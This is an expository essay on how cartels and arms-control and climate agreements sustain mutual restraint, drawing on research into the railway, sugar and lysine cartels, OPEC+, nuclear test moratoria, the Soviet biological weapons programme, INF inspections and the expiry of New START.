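Cartels show how mutual restraint works when money is at stake. Courts normally refuse to enforce agreements to sell less or charge more, and many countries punish the participants, so members have to monitor each other and retaliate on their own. Researchers can measure the prices, and internal records, sometimes available from prosecutors or archives, show what members knew about each other and why they acted as they did.

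### A railway cartel and its price wars

In the 1880s, the railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast formed a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee, which was legal at the time. Its manager, Albert Fink, announced the price each railway was supposed to charge. According to Ellison (2022), he could pay people to count the wagons leaving Chicago, so he knew how much each railway carried. He could not see whether a railway had secretly given a customer a discount. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, firms see the market price but not each other's output. In both cases, cartel members had to guess whether an unusual week was due to cheating or chance.

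Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly prices and shipments from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railways had switched between cooperation and price wars. A low price alone would not prove a price war, since costs or demand might have fallen. Porter therefore estimated supply and demand together, taking into account whether the Great Lakes were free of ice. When they were, ships took part of the grain, which reduced demand for rail transport but, he assumed, did not otherwise affect how the railways set their prices.

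Porter dated the price wars in two ways. When he used trade press reports, prices were about 46% higher in cooperative weeks than during wars. When he used a statistical model to sort the 328 weeks into two kinds of pricing, the difference rose to 72%. Prices averaged about 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in the rest, which made up roughly a quarter of the total. One drop, from 35 cents to 16 within a week, was too sudden to be explained by a change in costs. Porter rejected the hypothesis that no switch had taken place.

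A cartel that repeatedly collapsed from cheating and re-formed would also produce two levels of prices. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore examined when the price wars began. He estimated that a week of cooperation had a 97% chance of being followed by another, while a week of price war had a 7% chance of being followed by cooperation. These estimates imply that cooperation lasts about 38 weeks on average and a price war about 14, not far from the 40 and 10 weeks in Green and Porter's example. Ellison also found that cooperative prices were close to what a monopolist would have charged.

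The causes of the wars fit the theory less well. A war was somewhat more likely after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total demand had been unexpectedly high, but both effects were only marginally significant. They were also too weak to deter cheating, since according to Ellison a railway that cheated could have gained 10% in market share while raising the risk of a war by only a few percent. Perhaps Fink was too slow to punish, or reacted to something that is not in the data. Eight to eleven wars are too few to tell statistically. Ellison did find signs of periods in which demand was suspiciously high, which suggests that some railways were giving secret discounts, whereas in Green and Porter's model nobody cheats.

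Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, added data on grain prices. They found that the cartel tended to break down after grain prices in New York differed from futures-market predictions, and that unusual market shares did not explain the breakdowns. If they are right, the railways mostly punished each other for shocks that none of them had caused, much as the theory predicts. *The JEC Revisited* offers another explanation, the railways' heavy debts, and notes that a cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period.

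### Sugar refiners who rarely retaliated

Louis Placé, vice president of a sugar refinery in Philadelphia, wrote more than 500 pages of notes between January 1929 and mid-1930 on the meetings of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of fourteen firms with nearly all the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States. The notes are very frank because only about six of his colleagues read them. Genesove and Mullin used them in *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (2001) to find out how the members dealt with cheating.

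The Sugar Institute never fixed prices or market shares, but it regulated almost everything else about how refiners sold sugar, including banning quantity discounts and long-term contracts and requiring members to report every sale of damaged sugar. These rules left few legitimate reasons for one customer to pay less than another, so rivals could spot secret price cuts more easily. The rules seem to have worked. After the Institute was founded in December 1927, the margin between price and cost more than doubled as a share of the price, to about three-quarters of a realistic monopoly level.

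Members still cheated. One overpaid truckers, who then worked a few hours "free" for certain customers. Another knowingly sold to a dummy company acting for a forbidden broker. When the Institute uncovered such a case, the refiner usually confessed, offered a justification or blamed its broker, then stopped, and the matter ended there. If a violation was open or prolonged, the other refiners typically matched it, but only in the same respect. When one firm charged the lower barge rate for rail shipments, the others lowered only their rail rates, to the same level.

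The inspection formula in an earlier section implies that a party whose only penalty for being caught is having to stop will cheat unless detection is certain. The refiners' mild response therefore explains why cheating continued. Genesove and Mullin think the threat of massive retaliation against large-scale violations kept cheating within bounds. In the South, where refiners broke many rules at once, one firm threatened to have the entire code suspended in Texas so that everyone could "fight fire with fire".

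The refiners had good reasons to be lenient about smaller offences. A firm that retaliated alone might itself be accused of cheating, so it needed evidence that would convince the others. An Institute investigator once produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale. Placé examined it after the meeting and concluded that it was just part of the refiner's bookkeeping, and the Institute told all members about the error. If the refiners had started a price war at the first suspicion, they would have punished a firm without sound evidence that it had cheated.

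Another reason was that the firms sold their sugar through brokers, who earned a commission on every sale and so had a stronger incentive to cheat than the refiners did. A refiner could also use its broker to hide its own cheating. Refiners could not easily tell their brokers to obey the rules one month, ignore them during a price war, and obey them again afterwards. Governments and large companies may have similar trouble suspending and resuming a policy of restraint.

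For some rules, the Institute made retaliation quick without making it harsh. Refiners were supposed to deliver sugar within 30 days of a contract but kept granting extensions. The Institute had each refiner report its undelivered contracts every week and circulated the figures, so that the others could relax their own enforcement to the same degree almost at once. In nearly a hundred meetings, Genesove and Mullin found only four incidents that resembled refiners watching each other's market shares for signs of cheating, which economists have often assumed cartel members do. The refiners had better evidence of cheating than market shares, which were a noisy signal.

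### Sales reports and compensation

The makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, could not observe each other's prices or sales because they negotiated privately with industrial customers. In the early 1990s, the five largest producers agreed on sales quotas. According to *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011), each company reported its monthly sales to an executive at Ajinomoto, the largest of the five, who turned the figures into a scorecard for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

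The citric acid cartel of the same period worked similarly, with Swiss auditors checking the reports. In November 1991 its members decided that one company, Haarmann and Reimer, needed to buy 7,000 tons from a competitor, and it apparently did. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 had used a similar scheme earlier, in which a country paid 4 dollars into a common fund for every ton above its quota and received 2 dollars for every ton below it.

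Compensation of this kind avoids much of the waste of a price war, because the money one member loses goes to the others. Suppose each of five firms pays 4 for every ton it sells, and the other four share the money equally. A firm then pays 4 if it wins a sale and receives 1 if a rival wins it. The scheme therefore makes winning the sale worth 5 less to the firm, which gives it less reason to undercut the others.

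But a firm that hides a ton saves 4, and some firms did hide sales. Ajinomoto, which kept the lysine scorecard, concealed 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. Audits are of limited use here because, as Harrington and Skrzypacz point out, no document can prove that a firm made no sales beyond those its invoices show.

Firms rarely know exactly how much customers have bought in total, so they cannot reliably detect false reports by comparing that figure with the sum of the reports. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, the cartel is more likely to collapse when total reported sales are lower, so a firm that hides sales risks its own future profits. Reported sales also fall when customers buy less, so the cartel sometimes collapses even though every firm has told the truth. Greater patience does not eliminate the loss from these collapses, just as it does not eliminate the loss from false alarms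 in repeated games.

The scheme needs fairly predictable demand. In a simple version with five patient firms, where every level of demand within some range is equally likely, it is sure to work if the highest level is less than 1.67 times the lowest. With three firms, the highest can be up to three times the lowest. Harrington and Skrzypacz think demand is steady enough in many cartelised markets, since most swings in demand for such commodities can be foreseen.

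Their model proves that self-interested firms could have reported honestly under these rules. It is less clear whether fear of a collapse kept them honest, because little evidence shows that cartel members ever discussed what would happen if the reported total was too low. Still, the reports were often good enough to be useful. The sales figures exchanged in a carbonless paper cartel later proved accurate, and production in the citric acid cartel stayed very close to plan.

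### More information, or less

The sugar and lysine producers worked hard to learn what their competitors were doing. Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete got this information from a public authority. The firms used to give customers confidential discounts, and in 1993 the competition authority decided to publish the prices each firm actually charged, to increase competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard reported in 1997 that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year of the first publication, while general inflation was 1% to 2%. They could not explain the rise by higher costs or a construction boom. The likely reason is that a firm could no longer cut its price for one customer without its competitors finding out.

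This evidence covers one product in one small country, but it comes close to an experiment because an outside body changed what the firms could see. It also fits the theory of repeated games, in which better information about defection makes restraint easier to sustain.

Some cartels have nevertheless chosen to limit what their members learn about one another. The Sugar Institute circulated each refiner's undelivered contracts but combined some other figures into industry totals before reporting them back. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes a European cardboard cartel whose members reported their orders, production and sales to a Swiss company, which sent back combined figures.

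Sugaya and Wolitzky argued in a 2018 paper on privacy in cartels that detailed information can help a member choose the best moment to cheat. Suppose that each firm has promised to stay out of its rival's home market. High and low demand are equally likely there. Invading brings a gain of 3 when demand is high and 1 when it is low, and the rival's later response costs the invader 2.5. A firm that does not know the state of demand expects to gain only 2, so it keeps its promise. If it receives detailed reports on its rival's business, it will invade whenever demand is high.

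The Danish result is compatible with this argument because the two concern different information. Published concrete prices exposed firms that were undercutting, while reports on a rival's demand show how tempting it is to undercut. One set of sales figures may contain both kinds of information. Cartels may also have favored totals for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. The lysine producers shared each company's sales without apparent harm to their agreement.

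### What ends cartels, and which cartels we know about

The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years in the samples that Levenstein and Suslow compare, although economists once expected cheating to end most cartels quickly. Many cartels fell apart within a year, while others lasted for decades.

They also examined 19 industries that researchers had studied in detail, with 50 separate periods of cartel activity. New competitors ended just over a third of these periods, disputes over how to divide the gains ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three. In broader surveys of international cartels, by contrast, "cheating and disagreement" accounts for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns. Much of the gap arises because the surveys count cheating and disagreement together. If the case studies did the same, their figure would be about a third.

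The prominence of disputes over terms supports Fearon's argument that bargaining can be as great an obstacle as enforcement. Levenstein and Suslow add that the most successful cartels preferred to invest in monitoring so that they would not need costly punishments. In their view, an actual price war, as opposed to the threat of one, is rarely a sign of success. The sugar and lysine records fit this reading better than Green and Porter's.

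The ability to retaliate still matters. Dow, an American chemical company, had agreed with a German cartel to stay out of certain markets for bromine products. When war cut off German exports and Dow realised that the Germans could no longer punish it, it began selling in the markets reserved for them.

All these figures come from a biased selection of cartels. Prosecutors choose many of the cases, and nobody knows whether undetected cartels are more or less stable than detected ones. Historians depend on whatever records survive, and they tend to pick industries with a long or eventful history. That preference is probably one reason the average duration in the case studies is 14 years, although the median is six.

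The most serious gap in the records is failed attempts, because a group that never managed to cooperate may leave no trace. If seven in ten attempts broke down within months because of cheating, someone studying only the other three could still conclude that cheating seldom ends cartels. The records are therefore better evidence of how restraint can last than of how often it does. They are also weak evidence on whether good monitoring causes cartels to last, because firms may build elaborate monitoring systems only in industries where cooperation was already promising.

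### OPEC+ and visible overproduction

Levenstein and Suslow leave out cartels run by governments, which also care about economic stability and political influence. These cartels are more like the treaties and national policies that make mutual restraint hardest. The largest is OPEC+, an alliance of oil-exporting countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Russia.

Members have a reason to understate their production, so OPEC+ judges compliance by averaging the estimates of several outside organisations. In early 2025 it replaced some of them with firms such as Kpler, which tracks oil shipments. The estimates are inexact but can identify a country that exceeds its quota by a wide margin.

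Kazakhstan was the clearest case of overproduction in 2025. In March it produced about 1.85 million barrels a day against a quota of just under 1.5 million, after a consortium led by the American company Chevron expanded the country's largest oil field. Kazakhstan's energy minister said in April that the government could not order cuts at the big fields run by foreign companies and would put the national interest first. Iraq and Russia had also exceeded their quotas at times.

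OPEC+ asks members that have overproduced to compensate by later producing less than their quota. In April 2025 several of them, including Kazakhstan, submitted new schedules that ran until June 2026. Unlike a lysine producer that bought from its competitors, a country that misses these targets pays nothing. The missed cuts are just added to those it is still supposed to make, so the arrangement relies on voluntary restraint by countries that have already exceeded their quotas.

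Harsher retaliation would have to come from members with spare capacity, above all Saudi Arabia. In the early 1980s the Saudis cut their output severely to support the price of oil while other members exceeded their quotas. In 1985 they gave up and raised production, and the price fell by more than half.

Something similar may have happened in April 2025, when eight members announced that they would raise output in May by 411,000 barrels a day, about three times the planned increase. They cited healthy market conditions, but many observers saw it as a Saudi warning to the overproducers. By September the eight had reversed a joint cut of 2.2 million barrels a day, a year ahead of schedule. They later chose smaller increases for the end of the year and a pause in the first quarter of 2026.

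The motive is hard to establish, since Saudi Arabia also wanted to win back customers from producers outside the group. Lower prices were a blunt way to discipline Kazakhstan, if that was the aim, because they hurt every exporter, including those that had kept to their quotas. Kazakhstan went on producing far above its quota through the summer.

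## Arms-control and climate agreements

Arms-control agreements, like the oil exporters' quotas, have no court to enforce them. They have differed greatly in how much each side could see of the other, so comparing them gives a test of what verification adds. As with cartels, the test is rough because governments may accept close inspection mainly where they already want an agreement.

### A moratorium without inspectors

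Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and people around the world grew afraid of the fallout. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to police a test ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to 1 kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground ones down to 5 kilotons. The next day President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two countries did the same, and all three stopped that autumn.

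Nobody built the control posts, because the governments could not agree on who would staff them or who could order an inspection. The moratorium therefore rested on promises, which became looser as the talks went on. At the end of 1959 the United States declared itself free to resume testing but said it would give notice first. A few days later, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pledged not to test unless the Western countries did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear bomb the following month. This arguably released Khrushchev from his pledge, yet the Soviet Union did not resume testing for another year and a half.

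On 31 August 1961 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and it did so the next day. In the broadcast address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (The White House, 1962), President Kennedy said that the Soviets had carried out more than 40 tests in two months, after many months of secret preparation. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

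Kennedy also explained why the United States could not have kept its own tests ready. He said that leading scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place, and that large laboratories could not stay alert while waiting for another country to break an agreement. Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, report that this happened at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, where much of the testing staff had moved to other work in less than a year. A party that sincerely keeps a moratorium thus loses some of its ability to respond to a breach, while a party secretly preparing to end it does not.

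Kennedy concluded that the United States knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". But the inspections he wanted would probably not have prevented the Soviet breakout. *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* (Kennedy, 1962) describes their purpose as finding out whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion. The Soviet Union hid its preparations, which cause no tremors, and then tested openly.

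The parties had not agreed on what counted as a test either. In 1959 physicists at Los Alamos realised that an accident involving any of four types of American weapon might cause a nuclear explosion. With Eisenhower's approval, the laboratory carried out 35 underground experiments in which conventional explosives compressed small amounts of uranium or plutonium. The largest released as much nuclear energy as 0.4 pounds of high explosive. The American government ruled that these were not nuclear weapon tests and did not announce them. The ruling seems reasonable, but a Soviet official who learned of the experiments might have called them cheating.

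Burr and Montford attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure for new tests from Khrushchev's generals and the Pentagon during a crisis over Berlin. The motive looks more like temptation than fear that the other side was already testing in secret. Unverified restraint had still lasted 34 months, longer than one would expect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each government knew that the other could resume testing too, and neither wanted the world to blame it for the fallout.

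The negotiators then haggled over how many inspections a permanent ban would need. American officials began with 20 a year, came down to between 8 and 10, and would have considered 5 or 6. The Soviet Union offered 2 or 3. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman's model centres on this danger. In 1963 the three governments settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions from outside, and continued testing underground.

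### A ban that nobody could check

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons everywhere. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme.

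The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them belonging to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Its reserve factories could have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In *Biohazard*, his memoir of helping to run Biopreparat, Alibek recalls stocks of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

Soviet officials may have cheated because they thought the Americans were cheating, and they had some reason to think so. Before and after 1969, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research, some of which claimed a secret biological programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971 and stopped it by the middle of that year, shortly before the Soviet Union decided to expand its own programme. The historian Raymond Garthoff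 suggested in 2000 that the deception might have encouraged that decision. Alibek writes that he and his colleagues did not believe President Nixon's announcement that the American programme was over, and assumed the Americans were just hiding it better.

Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the Convention. Soviet intelligence never found any site in the United States where such weapons work was going on. He found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he could study, but these date from 1986 to 1992 and so are weak evidence about 1971. It is more telling that the programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. Leitenberg attributes its survival to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and the officials who ran military industry,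 all of whom had their own reasons to want it.

False beliefs may still have made the programme larger. In a history described in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. The evidence suggests that many insiders distrusted the Americans and that this distrust raised production of at least one weapon, but that the programme would have existed anyway. If so, proof of American compliance would have removed an excuse for the programme and might have reduced anthrax production, but it would probably not have made the Soviet Union comply.

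Outsiders also found it hard to learn what was happening. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain.

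The violation continued after it was detected. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government about it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, denied that it existed. Alibek delivered the official denial to a deputy foreign minister, who told him that "none of what is written here is true", according to a book presentation by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. The Western governments had many other matters to settle with Gorbachev, including the reunification of Germany, and did not want to weaken him. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officers who had run it in their posts. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

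### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, and each country's inspectors had watched the other destroy its missiles.

Inspectors first visited the declared bases and factories to check the numbers each government had reported. For the next 13 years, each side could also carry out short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10. A team named the site only after it had landed, and the host had nine hours to take it there. Because the host could not tell which site would be next, a small number of visits put all the declared sites at risk of inspection. Game theorists had described this advantage of random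 inspection in the 1960s.

Teams of up to 30 also lived next to one missile factory in each country and watched its gates around the clock. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. Part of it closely resembled part of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors could measure vehicles leaving the plant and X-ray containers large enough to hold an SS-20. At former SS-20 bases, they instead held a neutron detector outside the closed canister, which could tell the missiles apart because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one.

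These methods gave inspectors the information they needed and little more. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system, so neither side had to show the other how its warheads worked. Inspectors could not visit undeclared sites, so monitoring those was left to satellites. To make satellite monitoring easier, the United States could ask the Soviet Union several times a year to open the roofs of its mobile-missile garages. Banning a whole class of missile also made the evidence easier to interpret, since finding a single one would prove a violation, whereas a limit of 500 would have required a reliable count.

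It is hard to say how much of the restraint was due to the inspections. Gorbachev wanted the missiles gone and accepted terms his predecessors had refused, which is why the treaty was also such an effective signal. But the inspections let two governments that distrusted each other carry out the bargain without guessing whether the other side was complying.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. If the American account is right, Russia complied for only a few years after that. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that Russian violations had put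 the United States at an intolerable disadvantage. He quoted Iklé's 1961 argument that what counts is what happens after detection, and added that American missiles of the once-banned ranges were near deployment. By then twelve years had passed since the public accusation, a long time for a response meant to deter.

### The expiry of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It provided for data exchanges and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) says that Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. Russia said at the time that it would still respect the ceilings, so in its last years the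 treaty was largely a pair of promises that each side checked by satellite.

In September 2025 President Putin made a non-binding offer to keep to the ceilings for a year after New START ended if the United States did the same. President Trump said it sounded "like a good idea", but no negotiations followed, as SpaceWar reported. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it badly negotiated and "grossly violated" and asked for a new one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026).

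DiNanno called the treaty's expiry "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint", but most of his complaints concerned weapons the treaty had never covered. Russia had thousands of short-range nuclear weapons and was developing new systems such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He also recalled that in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each promised large cuts in short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. In his account, the United States kept its promise while Russia modernised and expanded its forces.

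His main argument was about China, which he said had used the period of American and Russian restraint to build up its own arsenal and would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The same logic applies in the five-party example from the first section, where an outsider did better by staying out while others held back. Perfect verification of Russia's conduct would not have answered this objection, because a third country's buildup reduces what the two members gain from restraint even when both comply.

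For a few months there was some doubt whether any informal restraint remained. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff) quotes an American official who said later in February that he knew of "no such agreement". In July a Russian ambassador, Gennady Gatilov, said that the United States was not yet talking of adding warheads but had confirmed it was ready to use its reserve capacity and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). DiNanno had listed similar options in February. In September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

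Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement contained no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it set no timetable. The main obstacle seems to be the terms. China has a little over 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each, so, as Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out, China has less reason to accept limits. Trump said that China had asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons in return for a halt, and that this would be hard for him. Fearon's account of bargaining fits this better than any theory of monitoring. In a small change,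 Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, though this omission does not commit China to anything.

### Accusations of secret tests

In the autumn of 2025 Trump told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno explained in his February speech that this referred to secret Russian and Chinese tests. He said China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, and had hidden its activities by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves. American officials later put the yield of the 2020 explosion at 10 tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

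Both accused governments deny testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the United States was inventing excuses to resume its own tests (Zhou, 2026, *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which Ambassador Li Song cited Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. Floyd had said that the organisation's network detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test.

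Floyd's first statement does not rule out a Chinese test, however, because the network reliably detects only explosions of about 500 tons or more, fifty times the alleged yield. In a second statement, Floyd said that one station had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart on the day in question, but that the data alone could not establish their cause. American officials say the signal came from a nuclear explosion. As of mid-February, no other government had confirmed the charge, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

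An on-site inspection would be the best way to settle the dispute, but members can request one only once the treaty is in force. That requires ratification by certain countries, including the United States and China, which have not ratified it, and Russia, which has withdrawn its ratification.

The dispute is partly about how small an explosion the monitoring system must be able to detect. The five original nuclear powers agreed that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and no seismic network can verify compliance. In October 2026 an American official, Christopher Yeaw, argued that the monitoring system was therefore unfit for purpose. Tests too small to detect may have little military value. Thorn and Westervelt wrote that the tiny experiments at Los Alamos could contribute almost nothing to the design of the more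 advanced warheads. But a 10-ton explosion would be about 50,000 times as powerful as the largest of those experiments, and Yeaw said that secret Russian tests could have helped Russia improve its short-range weapons.

China is accused of exploiting a gap in test monitoring. If the accusation is false and the United States resumes testing in response, three decades of restraint will end even though nobody cheated. Better instruments reduce the risk of both undetected tests and false alarms. France, Britain and the United States proposed talks on test monitoring in May 2026, and *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make decoupled tests easier to recognise. CNN reported in October that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied this.

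### High compliance and what it proves

Violations like the Soviet biological programme attract attention because most states keep most of their treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), took this as a sign that enforcement matters less than game theorists think. They argued that governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, feel obliged to keep them, and find it easier to go on complying than to reconsider once officials have built routines around them. When states fall short, the usual reasons are vague wording, a lack of money or administrative ability, and the time it takes to change an economy. The remedy is then to clarify the rules, publish information and help states that struggle. Sanctions are expensive, and governments seldom use them.

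Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that the compliance record is biased by selection, because states mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance without enforcement therefore shows only that the treaties were shallow. A deeper treaty requires states to depart further from what they would otherwise do, which increases the temptation to cheat and so the need for enforcement.

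To show this with the running example, suppose a treaty requires only a share x of full restraint. Let the rival gain 3x from a party's restraint and the party lose x², because the first cuts are the easiest. Full restraint (x = 1) gives the usual payoffs. If the rival detects any cheating, it defects too.

| Share of full restraint required | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff if both comply** | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 2 |
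| **Gain from undetected cheating** | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Detection needed** | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% |

With the treaty in the first column, almost any chance of detection deters defection, so an observer would see perfect compliance with hardly any enforcement. This would not show that the parties would also comply with the treaty in the last column, because they might well have chosen the first treaty knowing that they could not enforce the last.

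Several of the arms agreements fit this argument. The United States gave up biological weapons more than two years before it signed the convention banning them, so the treaty does little to explain its compliance. The test ban of 1963 left both superpowers free to test underground, and Burr and Montford think it even helped them develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The INF Treaty, which had by far the most intrusive inspections, is a better example of deep restraint.

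The managerial view still explains some things that enforcement theory does not. Much of the quarrel over nuclear testing is about what counts as a test, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Yeltsin failed to close the biological programme partly because he could not control his own officers. But vague wording cannot explain dozens of secret facilities and two decades of lying. Chayes and Chayes accepted that some violations are deliberate and considered them rare. That may be true of treaties in general, but rarity is less reassuring in arms control, where a single violation can decide the outcome.

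Statistical studies have not settled how much treaty compliance occurs because the states that join were already likely to comply. Members of the International Monetary Fund can promise, under Article VIII of its rules, not to restrict certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that make this promise impose fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that much of the difference comes from the kind of country that makes the promise. In response, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins compared similar countries and still found an effect. Treaties can probably both screen out reluctant states and constrain those that join.

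The first round of the Kyoto Protocol limited greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. All 36 countries that took part to the end complied, according to a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov and colleagues, but selection helps explain this record. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target by a wide margin. Russia and much of eastern Europe were far below their limits because their industries had collapsed after 1990, before the protocol existed.

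### Is climate policy this kind of problem?

Economists and political scientists have long treated climate change as a standard example of mutual restraint. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so each would prefer that the others make the cuts. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger (2020) argue that fear of free-riders explains little of what governments have done. They see the main conflict as one within each country, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers. Both theories predict weak policy, so we cannot tell which is right from the fact that governments have done too little.

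The timing of climate policy suggests that free-riding is not governments' main worry. If it were, they would wait for others to act and back out when others did. Several European countries instead taxed carbon in the early 1990s, before any treaty limited emissions. When the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, most other signatories ratified it anyway. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 because a new government had won an election, not because other countries had changed course.

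Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg argued in 2023 that the theory of collective action is consistent with governments ignoring their rivals' conduct, since a party in a prisoner's dilemma has the same best choice whatever the others do. The theory also allows for some action by governments on their own. Suppose that cutting emissions by x costs a country x²/2 and brings a benefit of 0.2x to each of five countries, itself included. Each country then does best by cutting 0.2 whatever the others do, so none waits for the others or retaliates against them. When all five do this, each gets a net benefit of 0.18. If all five cut 1, the level that is best for them jointly, each would get 0.5.

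This reply seems right, but it is compatible with much of Aklin and Mildenberger's argument. Unilateral action shows that governments don't simply wait for others to act, but it doesn't show that they have stopped free-riding. If a powerful coal industry doubles the political cost of cuts in the example, a country acting alone cuts 0.1 instead of 0.2. Domestic conflict can therefore explain most of the variation in cuts between countries and over time, even if free-riding makes all the cuts too small.

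The two motives are also hard to separate in what politicians say. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate agreement that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The first condition is about free-riders and the second about costs at home. A senator from a coal state had reason to mention China's emissions whether or not they affected his vote.

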